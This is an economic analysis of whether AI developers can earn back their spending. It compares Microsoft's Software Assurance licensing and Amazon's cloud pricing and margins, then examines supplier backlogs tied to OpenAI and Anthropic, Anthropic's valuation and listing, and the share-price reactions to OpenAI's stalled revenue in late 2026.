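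An extra copy of Windows cost Microsoft very little. Microsoft's cost of revenue, which includes manufacturing, distribution and customer support, was 13.7 per cent of sales in fiscal 2001, before the Xbox games console raised the figure. The company persuaded customers to move to more expensive editions. In fiscal 2002, its Windows revenue from computer makers rose by $939 million, although they reported shipping 5 per cent fewer units.

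### Paying in advance for unreleased software

Microsoft also sold rights to software it hadn't yet finished, much as AI developers hope to sign customers up for future models. Under Software Assurance, a scheme it announced in 2001, an organisation paid a yearly fee and could install any new version released during its contract, which typically lasted two or three years. The fee was 29 per cent of the licence price for desktop software and 25 per cent for server software, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Software Assurance* (2009). Barney's *SA Exposed* (2005) cites a Forrester estimate that software maintenance normally cost 21 per cent.

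Whether this was a good deal depended on how often Microsoft released a new version. The table gives the fees a customer would pay between versions as a share of the price of a new licence.

| Years between versions | Desktop fees | Server fees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 50% |
| 3 | 87% | 75% |
| 4 | 116% | 100% |
| 5 | 145% | 125% |

A customer without Software Assurance could wait and pay full price for the new version when it came out. Software Assurance therefore saved money only if the next desktop version arrived within about three and a half years, or the next server version within four. The research firm Gartner gave buyers the same advice, according to Datamation's *Whats Right About Software Assurance*.

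Customers took the risk of delay because Microsoft promised future versions only on a "when-and-if-available basis", according to its *Note 1-Accounting Policies*. eWEEK's *Users Balk at Software Assurance* reports that many early buyers expected new versions of Windows and Microsoft's SQL Server database during their first contract, but Microsoft postponed both. The next desktop version, Windows Vista, took about five years. iTnews' *Users lament Microsoft's overpriced Software Insurance* calculates that subscribers paid 145 per cent of the retail price while they waited.

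Customers whose contracts ended just before a release did even worse. Those with the diagram program Visio 2007 Professional paid about $400 for three years of cover that ended before the next version came out, according to International Business Times' *Software Assurance punishes some loyal Microsoft customers, encourages others to skip upgrades*. Chris Munger, an IT manager who described himself as a Microsoft stalwart, told Barney that he felt "seriously burned and taken advantage of". The scheme worked well for the furniture company Lincoln Office, which bought cover for its email server in 2001 and received the 2003 version before the cover ended.

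Prices could also fall during a contract. Customers with Software Assurance for the Enterprise edition of Office 2007 paid about $31 a year more than those with the edition below it. Microsoft later cut the Enterprise price to that of the lower edition and cancelled any plans for a 2010 version, according to International Business Times' *Software Assurance makes Microsoft less competitive*. A business that commits to a minimum spend on AI similarly risks prices falling before its contract ends.

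### Why customers still paid

Microsoft made upgrading more expensive for organisations with volume licences. It stopped selling them cheaper version upgrades, so those without upgrade rights had to buy full new licences. Directions on Microsoft's *Pricing and Licensing* (2003) gives the example of the Exchange email server, which also required a new licence for each user. These licences were about $67 each before discounts, or about $67,000 for a firm with 1,000 users.

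Gartner warned that customers who did nothing before 31 July 2002 could pay up to 45 per cent more for licences at their next upgrade, according to Redmond Magazine's *Gartner* (2002). Barney adds that some customers felt pressured by Microsoft's sales staff, and one IT executive said Microsoft had threatened an audit if his organisation didn't sign.

Some customers found other reasons to keep paying. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Sweetens Licensing 6.0 Pot* (2003) reports that Microsoft added services at no extra charge in 2003 after complaints. The credit-scoring company Fair Isaac used these services to reduce its support costs, according to Bekker's *Microsoft Licensing* (2005). Regular payments also made budgeting easier.

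Microsoft wanted income that didn't depend on when it released new versions. Microsoft's *Note 4-Unearned Revenue* shows that money it had billed under volume licences but not yet recorded as revenue rose from $4.16 billion in June 2002 to $5.47 billion a year later. Some of this came from the older upgrade scheme, so we can't attribute the whole increase to Software Assurance.

The evidence on renewals is mixed. In 2005, Microsoft told Bekker that 66 to 75 per cent of large customers renewed their Enterprise Agreements, which included upgrade rights. In a Forrester survey reported by iTnews, 26 per cent of companies with contracts about to expire planned to cancel, and only 11 per cent said they would definitely renew. But nearly a third hadn't decided, and companies negotiating a renewal have good reason to sound reluctant. Microsoft was worried enough to plan incentives for customers who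 had missed Vista, according to eWEEK's *Microsoft to Pay Reparations for Vista Office Delays*.

Software Assurance showed that a company can collect money for a product before it exists, but it is a weaker precedent for AI developers. Microsoft could withdraw its cheap upgrade because most customers had no good alternative, whereas an AI developer that did this could lose customers to a rival. AI developers release new models much more often than Microsoft released new versions of Windows, so customers who paid in advance would rarely wait years for an upgrade. But customers who pay by the token can usually try a new model on the day it comes out, so they have little reason to pay in advance for access.

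### Linux, Windows and Oracle

Free software pushed down Microsoft's prices in the parts of the market where it was a serious alternative to Windows. The first netbooks, small and cheap laptops that became popular around 2008, ran the open-source operating system Linux. Microsoft responded by offering computer makers an old version of Windows at a low price. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2009 that Microsoft was collecting less than $15 per netbook, compared with an estimated $50 to $60 for Vista on an ordinary computer.

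The price of renting a machine from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, also depends on whose software it runs. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2021) estimated that, after adjusting for features such as memory, a machine with Linux cost about 29 per cent less than one with Windows in a typical quarter. AWS would be paying a licence fee for Windows.

The difference was much larger for databases. The estimates imply that a machine running Oracle's database, licence included, cost roughly four times as much as one running MySQL, which is open source. Customers who already owned an Oracle licence paid about the same as MySQL users, so the licence accounted for nearly all of the difference.

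These prices don't measure how many customers Oracle kept. A customer might stay because switching takes a lot of work, as it did for Amazon. Amazon sells databases that compete with Oracle's and had good reason to stop using Oracle's, but it didn't turn off the last one in its consumer business until October 2019. By its own account, Amazon moved 75 petabytes (75 million gigabytes) of data out of nearly 7,500 databases and cut its database costs by more than 60 per cent. A company with fewer engineers might well have kept paying Oracle, even if it could have saved as much.

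### Amazon's cloud prices before and after 2014

Byrne and colleagues collected the prices that AWS posted online from 2009 to 2016, using the Internet Archive for older pages. They built hedonic indexes for computing, which customers rent by the hour, and for databases. For storage they used a matched-model index, since a terabyte of disk space is much the same product every year. The table gives the average yearly price change in each index.

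| Service | To the end of 2013 | 2014 to 2016 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, from 2009 | −5.1% | −10.5% | −6.9% |
| Databases, from 2010 | −3.3% | −22.6% | −11.6% |
| Storage, from 2009 | −12.1% | −25.1% | −17.3% |

The computing figure for 2014 to 2016 may be too small. The study's own quarterly index fell about 14.5 per cent a year, from 77.95 at the end of 2013 to 48.72 at the end of 2016.

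Microsoft began posting its cloud prices in early 2014, and Google followed later that year. Byrne and colleagues suspect that AWS cut its prices partly in response. The timing fits, but prices changed in very few quarters. The price of computing fell 28 per cent in the first quarter of 2014 and then didn't change for nearly two years. AWS also replaced most of its machines at that time, so better hardware could explain some of the drop. The new machines were far more powerful than the old ones but cost about the same, so the posted prices alone hardly show the drop.

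The prices customers paid may have fallen faster than these indexes. The computing and database figures cover only machines rented without a commitment, and AWS charges less to customers who reserve capacity in advance or buy in bulk. Byrne and colleagues think many customers moved to these cheaper plans as they gained experience. They had no data on how much of each product customers bought, so the indexes give a rarely used machine the same weight as a popular one.

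### Amazon's margin fell, then recovered

Amazon first published separate profits for AWS in April 2015, along with figures for the previous year. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) gives the latest results, and Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022* gives the results from a year earlier.

| Period | Sales | Operating income | Margin |
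|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2014 | $1.05 billion | $0.245 billion | 23% |
| First quarter of 2015 | $1.57 billion | $0.265 billion | 17% |
| Full year 2016 | $12.2 billion | $3.1 billion | 25% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $33.0 billion | $11.4 billion | 35% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 39% |

The first two rows leave out stock-based pay, which Amazon began deducting from AWS's published results in 2016, so the recovery was larger than the table shows.

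The price cuts of 2014 seem to have hurt AWS's margins. A year later, sales had risen by 49 per cent but operating income by only 8 per cent. Margins then recovered while quality-adjusted prices were still falling, and they are now much higher than before the cuts. For the margin to rise from 17 to 39 per cent in eleven and a half years, AWS's costs per unit had to fall only about 2.6 per cent a year faster than its prices.

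Despite its 39 per cent margin, Amazon had a free cash flow (the money left after buying equipment) of −$42.4 billion over the year to September 2026, mainly because of spending on AI, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is likely to last, so most of this spending hasn't yet reduced operating income. If the equipment loses its value sooner than Amazon expects, future margins will be lower.

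### How AWS kept its margin

The chips and disks that AWS buys have become much cheaper for what they do, so AWS could cut its prices without giving up profit. It also designs some of its own chips. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Amazon told investors these chips saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon presumably keeps some of the saving as well.

Higher volume also helped, because AWS could spread the cost of its software and engineers over much more usage. Its revenue grew by 55 per cent in 2016, according to Byrne and colleagues. If all its prices fell by 10.5 per cent that year, customers must have used about 73 per cent more of its services.

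AWS also added services that are harder to compare than rented machines. In 2014 it launched Lambda, which runs a customer's code on demand and charges only for the time it runs. A programmer who builds around Lambda saves time but may have to rewrite the program to move it to Google's cloud. Byrne and colleagues cite the view that basic infrastructure becomes a commodity when computing is abundant, and that the profit moves to the platforms and applications built on it.

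Advance commitments let AWS buy hardware with less risk. A customer who reserves machines for a year gets a lower price but pays even if the machines sit idle. AWS's customers have reportedly signed for $578 billion of future purchases, about three years of sales at the current pace. Anthropic, by comparison, had less than 11 weeks of sales under contract in September. Its own minimum commitment to Amazon equals nearly a fifth of Amazon's backlog. Some of AWS's committed revenue therefore comes from AI developers that have much less committed revenue themselves.

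Customers also find it hard to leave. AWS has long charged about 9 cents a gigabyte for moving data out, with discounts for large amounts, so a firm with 100 terabytes would pay roughly $8,000. In 2024 it dropped this charge for customers who were leaving altogether. For large firms, the bigger obstacle was probably always the work of rewriting programs, retraining staff and keeping everything running during the move. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers switched provider each year.

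### How much innovators usually keep

Microsoft and Amazon are unusually successful, so their margins are a poor guide to what an innovator can expect. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated the average share of the gains from new technology that innovators keep. He reasoned that if they kept all the gains, costs would fall and profits would rise while prices stayed the same, and that if they kept none, prices would fall as much as costs. From data on productivity, prices and profits in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001, he concluded that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total gains.

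This figure combines the share of the gains that innovators kept at first, about 7 per cent, with the rate at which their extra profit then shrank as others caught up, about 20 per cent a year. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year for ever. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, and so on. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the innovator's profits are worth about $26 today and the whole gain is worth $1,100, so the innovator keeps about 2.3 per cent of the total.

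AI developers may keep a larger share of the gains at first but lose it faster. If a developer kept half the gains in the first year and its profit then shrank by 90 per cent a year, it would end up with 5 per cent of the gains. That is only about twice the final share in Nordhaus's estimate, although the starting share would be seven times as high.

Nordhaus had to infer this from broad economic statistics, which measure improvements in quality badly. He chose the 20 per cent rate by judgement rather than estimating it directly. His 2.2 per cent figure covers only profit above the normal return on capital, so an innovator that keeps that share has already recovered its costs and earned an ordinary return. The figure is also an average over the whole economy, which makes it a poor guide to any one company.

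In Friar's example of the $12,000 AI tool, the seller collects 2.4 per cent of the value, which is very close to Nordhaus's average. But the seller still has to pay for computing and research out of that revenue, so it could end up with a smaller share of the gains than innovators have usually kept. It could still make a lot of money from that small share if enough engineers used the tool.

### Where AI differs from software and the cloud

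Serving a model costs more than copying a program. If Microsoft's costs are 14 per cent of a product's price, it can halve the price and still have a gross margin of 72 per cent. If an AI developer spends 40 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, the same price cut would reduce its margin from 60 to 20 per cent unless its costs also fell. AI is more like cloud computing in this respect, but AI prices are falling much faster. The price of a given level of AI performance falls as far in one quarter as the price of AWS's database service would have fallen in about two and a half years at its fastest rate.

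AI developers also have to replace their products far more often than software companies did. Microsoft sold Windows XP for about five years before Vista arrived, while OpenAI replaced GPT-5 after four months. Microsoft spent $4.66 billion on research and development in fiscal 2003, or 14 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI spent an estimated $15 billion on it in 2025, which was more than its entire revenue, so even software margins of 80 per cent would not cover it. AWS also has an advantage over AI developers because it can use an old server for many kinds of work, whereas customers may have little use for an old model once a better one costs the same.

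This difference should shrink if developers' revenue keeps growing faster than their research budgets. Anthropic's results for 2026 suggest this can happen. But Microsoft could delay Vista for years without losing most of its customers to another operating system, and no AI developer today could safely delay a new model that long.

Changing AI models is usually easier than moving a database. A billion tokens of text take up about 4 gigabytes, which would cost around 36 cents to move out of AWS at 9 cents a gigabyte. A firm also doesn't have to transfer years of records before it can start using the new model. It still has to test the model and adjust the instructions, and an AI agent that has learned the firm's documents and habits could eventually be as hard to replace as Oracle's database.

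Using Microsoft and Amazon as precedents also introduces a bias, because both companies succeeded. WordPerfect and Lotus led the markets for word processors and spreadsheets in the 1980s, and both lost to Microsoft. Someone who correctly predicted in 1985 that office software would make huge profits could still have invested in the wrong company. In AI, the leading developers change places every few months.

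Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models to exist within two or three years, according to 鲍. He thinks most companies will use several of them, sometimes within the same application. Amazon would benefit from this because it sells models from many developers through its Bedrock service and would be paid whichever one a customer chose. The developers would have to compete for each task.

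## Forecasts, share prices and the flow of investment

Amazon can profit whichever AI developer wins, but only if developers together earn enough to pay for the data centres it is building. It has to build them years before it knows whether developers will earn that much.

### From an expectation to a data centre

Investors buy shares in a developer such as OpenAI because they expect its future models to bring in a lot of revenue. OpenAI uses their money to sign multi-year contracts for computing capacity. A supplier such as Oracle reports its contract with OpenAI as remaining performance obligations, usually called backlog. It shows the backlog to lenders, borrows to build data centres and orders chips from Nvidia. All this can happen before anyone has paid to use the models that will run in those data centres.

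AI developers' computing contracts are much larger than their current sales. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed deals for AI computing at their maximum value. OpenAI's deals total $730.4 billion, nearly 15 times its annualised revenue, and Anthropic's total $671.5 billion. The Anthropic figure is well below the $900.9 billion in the company's own prospectus, so this small tracker's count is only a rough guide.

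Suppliers pay for the building work in different ways. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that its operations had brought in $55.4 billion of cash over three months, of which $19.6 billion was left after paying for buildings and equipment. Oracle has had to rely on outside money, and in February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year by borrowing and selling new shares. If OpenAI couldn't pay its bills, Microsoft would lose some profit, but Oracle would also still have to repay its lenders.

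### How much of the backlog comes from two customers

The table shows each supplier's backlog alongside its contracts with the two developers. The spending plans for Amazon and Alphabet date from February 2026, and Oracle's figures date from December 2025. The contract values for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from AIStockWire, and Alphabet's comes from Anthropic's prospectus.

| Supplier | Capital spending | Backlog | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic |
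|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion in July to September 2026 | $677 billion | about $300 billion |
| Amazon | about $200 billion planned for 2026 | $578 billion | about $248 billion |
| Alphabet | $175 billion to $185 billion planned for 2026 | probably over $340 billion | at least $121 billion, from Anthropic |
| Oracle | about $50 billion planned for the year to May 2026 | $523 billion | about $300 billion, from OpenAI |

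中财网's *AI基建万亿美元订单托底 云厂商分化加剧* (2026) puts the combined backlog of the three largest cloud companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, at more than $1.6 trillion in the second quarter. Microsoft had $678 billion of that, and Amazon later reported a backlog of $578 billion. Assuming Amazon's backlog was no larger in the second quarter, Alphabet's is estimated at $344 billion or more.

On these figures, the two developers account for about 43 per cent of Amazon's backlog and 57 per cent of Oracle's. Anthropic's minimum is at most about 35 per cent of Alphabet's backlog. The true shares could be lower, because developers have already used some of the capacity they signed for and suppliers may leave conditional deals out of their backlogs.

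Microsoft's disclosures allow a better estimate. After OpenAI's $250 billion commitment, Microsoft's backlog rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. OpenAI then made up 45 per cent of the total, or about $281 billion, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

The backlog grew 84 per cent in the year to June 2026, or 25 per cent excluding OpenAI. The whole backlog was $368 billion in June 2025, so customers other than OpenAI accounted for at most $460 billion of the new total. That leaves at least $218 billion, or 32 per cent of the total, for OpenAI. Its share was probably between a third and two-fifths.

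Microsoft also said that just over 10 per cent of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from frontier developers such as OpenAI. These developers account for a much larger share of the revenue it has under contract.

Even a signed contract may not cover the whole life of the equipment. In January, an analyst asked Microsoft how it would recover its spending when its contracts ran for 2.5 years on average and it expected its hardware to last six years. Microsoft replied that it had already sold much of its new AI capacity for the hardware's full useful life. That is consistent with the 2.5-year average, which includes shorter contracts for products such as Office. But a supplier that rents out a six-year machine on a three-year contract has to find a customer for the other three years, probably at a lower price.

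### When the supplier owns part of the customer

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the cloud company's services. Those services cost $6 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales and $4 billion of profit, and owns shares it bought for $10 billion. In effect, it has swapped $6 billion of computing for the shares. If the developer fails and the shares become worthless, the cloud company has lost $6 billion, even though it reported a profit on the sales.

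The sales are real, since the developer used the computers. But an outside investor who sees $10 billion of new orders may take them as a sign that customers want AI, when the money came from the supplier.

Suppliers' investments in AI developers cover only part of what the developers have promised to spend with them. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, roughly 5 per cent of the $250 billion OpenAI has committed to spend with Microsoft. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy another $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over eight years. Even if OpenAI received the full $50 billion and spent it all on those services, it would have to find the other $50 billion elsewhere.

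The shares also affect suppliers' profits directly. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake between April and June. In the following quarter its net income rose 32 per cent, but only 18 per cent excluding its OpenAI investments, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. If investors became less hopeful about developers, a supplier could lose orders and have to write down its shares in them at the same time.

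### What a $965 billion valuation assumed

Anthropic's last funding round before it went public valued the company at $965 billion. In June, PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculated what the company would have to earn to justify that valuation.

PitchBook, a research firm, assumed that investors want a return of 12 per cent a year and that Anthropic's free cash flow will grow by 3 per cent a year after 2030. It concluded that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. A simplified version of the calculation is

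*V* = *F* × (1 + *g*) / (*r* − *g*) / (1 + *r*)⁴

where *V* is the value today, *F* the free cash flow in 2030, *g* its later growth and *r* the return investors require. The first division gives the value in 2030 of all later cash flow, and the second brings it back four years. With *F* at $133 billion, the answer is about $965 billion.

PitchBook then estimated how much revenue would produce that cash. It expected a mature company with gross margins of 40 to 50 per cent to turn 30 to 35 per cent of its revenue into free cash flow. At 35 per cent, $120 billion of cash would require about $345 billion of revenue, and at 30 per cent, $135 billion would require $450 billion. Anthropic expected annualised revenue of $50 billion by the end of June, so its sales would have to grow seven- to ninefold in four years.

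The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Value |
|---|---|
| None | $965 billion |
| Investors require 10% a year | $1,330 billion |
| Investors require 15% a year | $650 billion |
| Cash flow grows by 4% a year after 2030 | $1,100 billion |
| Anthropic reaches the same cash flow a year late | $860 billion |
| Anthropic earns half the cash flow | $480 billion |

About 43 per cent of the value in this calculation comes from cash that Anthropic would earn after 2040. Anyone who accepts the assumptions is betting that the company will still have a good margin on models several generations away. If competition removed the margin in 2040, a buyer at $965 billion would have overpaid by more than $400 billion.

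PitchBook's pessimistic case values Anthropic at $180 billion to $290 billion, with gross margins below 35 per cent. Lower margins explain only part of this low valuation, because the case also assumes revenue of only $150 billion to $200 billion. The middle case uses the same 40 to 50 per cent margins as the $965 billion calculation, but it assumes revenue of only $250 billion to $350 billion and values the company at $550 billion to $875 billion. Lower revenue alone could therefore have made Anthropic's price too high.

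PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin by subtracting all of its computing costs, including those for research, from its revenue. By that measure the margin was 52 per cent in the second quarter and 42 per cent in the third, both above the 40 per cent needed to justify the valuation. The true gross margin is probably much higher, since most of Anthropic's computing isn't used to serve customers.

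### The listing in November

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 19 November. The shares closed their first day up 17 per cent, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Under PitchBook's assumptions, Anthropic would need about $240 billion of free cash flow and $690 billion to $800 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify that price. Amazon's total sales in 2025 were about $717 billion.

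Most of the rise in Anthropic's value came from higher revenue, so the higher price doesn't mean investors had become much more optimistic about growth. In June they paid about 20.5 times its annualised revenue of $47 billion. In November they paid about 21.6 times its October figure of $81 billion. But a similar multiple on a larger business does mean that investors expected it to add far more revenue in dollars.

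By 4 December the shares had risen to about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That price values Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion, or 27 times its October revenue.

We can't work out from a share price exactly what investors expect. If they were content with a return of 10 per cent a year, revenue of only $500 billion to $580 billion in 2030 would justify the first-day price. They may also disagree about which outcome is most likely. An investor who saw a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic would be worth $4 trillion and a 60 per cent chance that it would be worth $250 billion could reasonably buy shares at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, while thinking the company would probably lose most of its value.

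### How good have the forecasts been?

Anthropic has beaten its forecasts by a wide margin. In October 2025, Reuters reported that the company was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion by the end of 2026, or $26 billion in its best case. Two months before the end of 2026, it had reached $81 billion. Forecasts made only weeks ahead were also too low. Anthropic expected annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of June, and announced $65 billion for July. It expected a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million before share-based pay, and made $974 million after deducting that expense.

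In spring 2025, OpenAI forecast revenue of $12.7 billion for the year, according to Bloomberg, and it booked slightly more, $13.07 billion. This year has been much less steady. According to Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had grown by 77 per cent in the third quarter. That implies a rise from about $28 billion at the end of June to nearly $50 billion at the end of September.

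Two months later it was still about $50 billion. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 3 December that this was almost a fifth below OpenAI's internal outlook for the fourth quarter, which must have been a little over $60 billion. To reach that outlook, OpenAI would have needed to add about $12 billion in December, after adding almost nothing in those two months.

The *Journal* partly blamed the stall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Forlini adds that Google's latest model has been taking market share and that Amazon has just released an open one. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* that a source told CNBC that OpenAI "believes broader trend lines remain strong". OpenAI also told Forlini that its advertising was growing rapidly. OpenAI's growth may well recover, since Anthropic's also slowed sharply over the summer.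 But the stall suggests that one disappointing release can stop a developer's growth for at least two months.

A slowdown in revenue doesn't always mean weaker demand. An investment report that 中财网 summarised in September attributed a slowdown at frontier developers to cheaper algorithms and capacity shortages. Cheaper algorithms could reduce what customers pay for the same amount of work, but a developer with fixed bills for capacity would still have to pay them.

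OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, more than it had forecast, according to a report that Forlini cites. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last nearly three years at that rate. Raising more money has become harder. Deutscher reports that OpenAI has cut the amount it is seeking from $30 billion to $20 billion and lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion.

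These records cover two companies and mostly concern forecasts for a year ahead or less. The long contracts depend on forecasts for 2030 and later, which nobody can check yet. OpenAI told investors in February that it expected more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030, according to CNBC. Revenue would have to grow by about 54 per cent a year for four years to reach that level from $50 billion. That is slower than it grew in 2025, but from a far larger base.

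### A change of definition moves the market

On 8 October the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the $68 billion that newspapers had been quoting. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to customers including OpenAI, fell 8 per cent that day. Oracle fell 5.5 per cent and Nvidia 2.9 per cent, according to Wheatley.

The $18 billion difference between the two figures came from how sales were counted, not from lost sales. A source told the newspaper that the $68 billion figure included all of partners' sales, as Anthropic's figures do, while the lower figure included only OpenAI's share. Investors who thought the full $68 billion would reach OpenAI had good reason to reconsider whether it could pay its suppliers, but those who already knew the definition learned very little.

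Cape Fear Advisors caution that the record shows only that share prices fell after a report. They searched the filings of seven suppliers whose shares fell and found no mention of OpenAI in any filed that day or the next, so investors had no new information from the suppliers themselves.

### The fall on 4 December

Technology shares fell again after the *Journal*'s report on OpenAI's missed outlook. CoreWeave dropped 12 per cent, and two similar companies, Nebius and Iren, each dropped 11 per cent. Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 2.4 per cent.

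Some of the fall in chip shares surely came from Nvidia's own troubles. The day before, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced senators over the suspected diversion of its chips to China. On the day of the fall, the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly filing, while regulators were already looking into its accounts. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 per cent. The government also reported that American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected strong growth.

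SoftBank, a Japanese company that invested early in OpenAI, gives a cleaner test because its shares trade in Tokyo, where the market closes before the American one opens. The shares rose as much as 15 per cent that morning but finished down 7 per cent, about 19 per cent below their peak. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) links the reversal to the report on OpenAI. The Senate hearing ended before the early gain, so it can't easily explain the reversal, and the American jobs figures came out after Tokyo had closed.

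The losses were also concentrated in AI. More S&P 500 companies were rising than falling with an hour of trading left, the Associated Press reported. Investors evidently thought OpenAI's revenue mattered to the companies that supply and fund it, which is reasonable if those companies depend on OpenAI's future income.

Anthropic's shares rose 4 per cent. If investors had decided that nobody would make money from models, its shares should have fallen too. Some investors may have expected Anthropic to win OpenAI's customers, or to benefit if OpenAI had less to spend. But suppliers can't easily replace one developer with the other. A data centre that Oracle builds for OpenAI can serve Anthropic only if Anthropic wants it, and Oracle and Anthropic would still have to agree a price.

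### DeepSeek in January 2025

Investors had a similar scare almost two years earlier. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its open-weight model R1 and reported that the computing for the underlying model's final training run cost only about $5.6 million, a figure that excluded earlier research. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

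Investors feared that customers wouldn't pay much for a closed model when they could have a similar one for almost nothing. They were partly right, since the price of that level of performance fell very quickly. They also feared, wrongly, that developers would need fewer chips. Within two weeks, Alphabet announced plans to spend $75 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion. Both ended up spending more. In July, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

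The episode suggests that a sudden fall in share prices is a poor guide to later spending. Cheaper models gave people more uses for AI, and developers used efficient methods to build better models instead of spending less. But Nvidia's recovery doesn't prove that developers will earn back what they spent, because Nvidia collects its money when it sells the chips.

DeepSeek raised doubts about how much computing developers would need, which rising AI use could answer. The December 2026 news of OpenAI's stalled revenue raises a different doubt, about whether a very large customer can pay for the computing it has ordered. If OpenAI can't pay, rising AI use will help its suppliers only if they gain new customers who pay enough to replace OpenAI.

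### Reasons to build besides future licence income

Cloud companies already have customers waiting. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in October that demand still exceeded available supply, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had grown 48 per cent in a year. The company's cash spending on equipment was still 14 per cent below analysts' forecasts, which Hood attributed partly to late deliveries from outside suppliers of computing. A company building only for customers it hoped to find in 2030 would be under less pressure to get machines running this quarter.

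*微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the $45.2 billion Microsoft spent in the September quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Microsoft has to recover the cost of these within about six years, so the return on them depends mostly on present demand and the next few generations of models. Buildings and power connections last much longer, so their return depends more on the distant future.

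However, some of today's demand results from investors' hopes. When Anthropic rents computers to train its next model, it may be paying with money from investors who expect that model to earn a great deal. Microsoft's disclosures separate frontier developers from other customers, and in the June quarter, all the growth in its backlog came from the other customers. Their orders are better evidence of present demand, although some of these customers are young AI companies that also rely on investors' money.

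Companies also spend on AI to protect their existing business. Suppose a search company is worth $2 trillion and has a 15 per cent chance of losing all of that value to a rival with better AI. It could sensibly spend up to $300 billion to remove that risk, even if its models never brought in an extra dollar. Its accounts would then show a large cost and no new income, even though the spending was worthwhile.

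Meta is the closest thing to a test of this motive. It earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and doesn't run a large cloud business. Yet AIStockWire counts $65.2 billion in Meta contracts for outside computing, and Meta also builds its own data centres. Expected licence income can explain only a small part of this spending. Meta can profit from a better model by showing people more suitable advertisements, regardless of the price of tokens.

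Microsoft can also use its own models to reduce what it pays for other companies' models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in July that one of its small models did the most common tasks in Excel about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, at a much lower cost. He also described a system in which "every model is substitutable". Microsoft can recover what it spends on developing such a model by paying OpenAI less, which reduces OpenAI's licence revenue.

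Fear of falling behind is harder to separate from greed. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet told investors in 2024 that investing too little was a much bigger risk than investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Executives who want to justify large budgets have good reason to say this. Still, Alphabet and Meta are rich enough to survive a mistake, while Oracle and CoreWeave have borrowed heavily and may not survive one.

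Developers such as Anthropic also hope that AI will speed up AI research. This plan still depends on licence income, because a better research system has to produce something that customers will pay for, but the income may come later. A developer may accept several years of weak margins if it expects to pull far ahead afterwards, so low revenue in 2027 wouldn't necessarily make it stop investing. The investment is also more like an option on products nobody has designed yet than a bet on forecast token sales.

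One way to tell these motives apart is to see which companies keep spending when developers' revenue disappoints. Three weeks after October's report on OpenAI's revenue, Microsoft said it expected to raise its spending to more than $50 billion in the next quarter. That fits a company with other customers and an existing business to defend, but Microsoft had probably ordered most of the equipment months earlier. OpenAI's stall in the fourth quarter is a better test, but suppliers haven't yet announced new budgets since it became public. If Oracle and CoreWeave cut spending while Microsoft and Meta don't, that would suggest the first two had been building mainly because of OpenAI's expected income.
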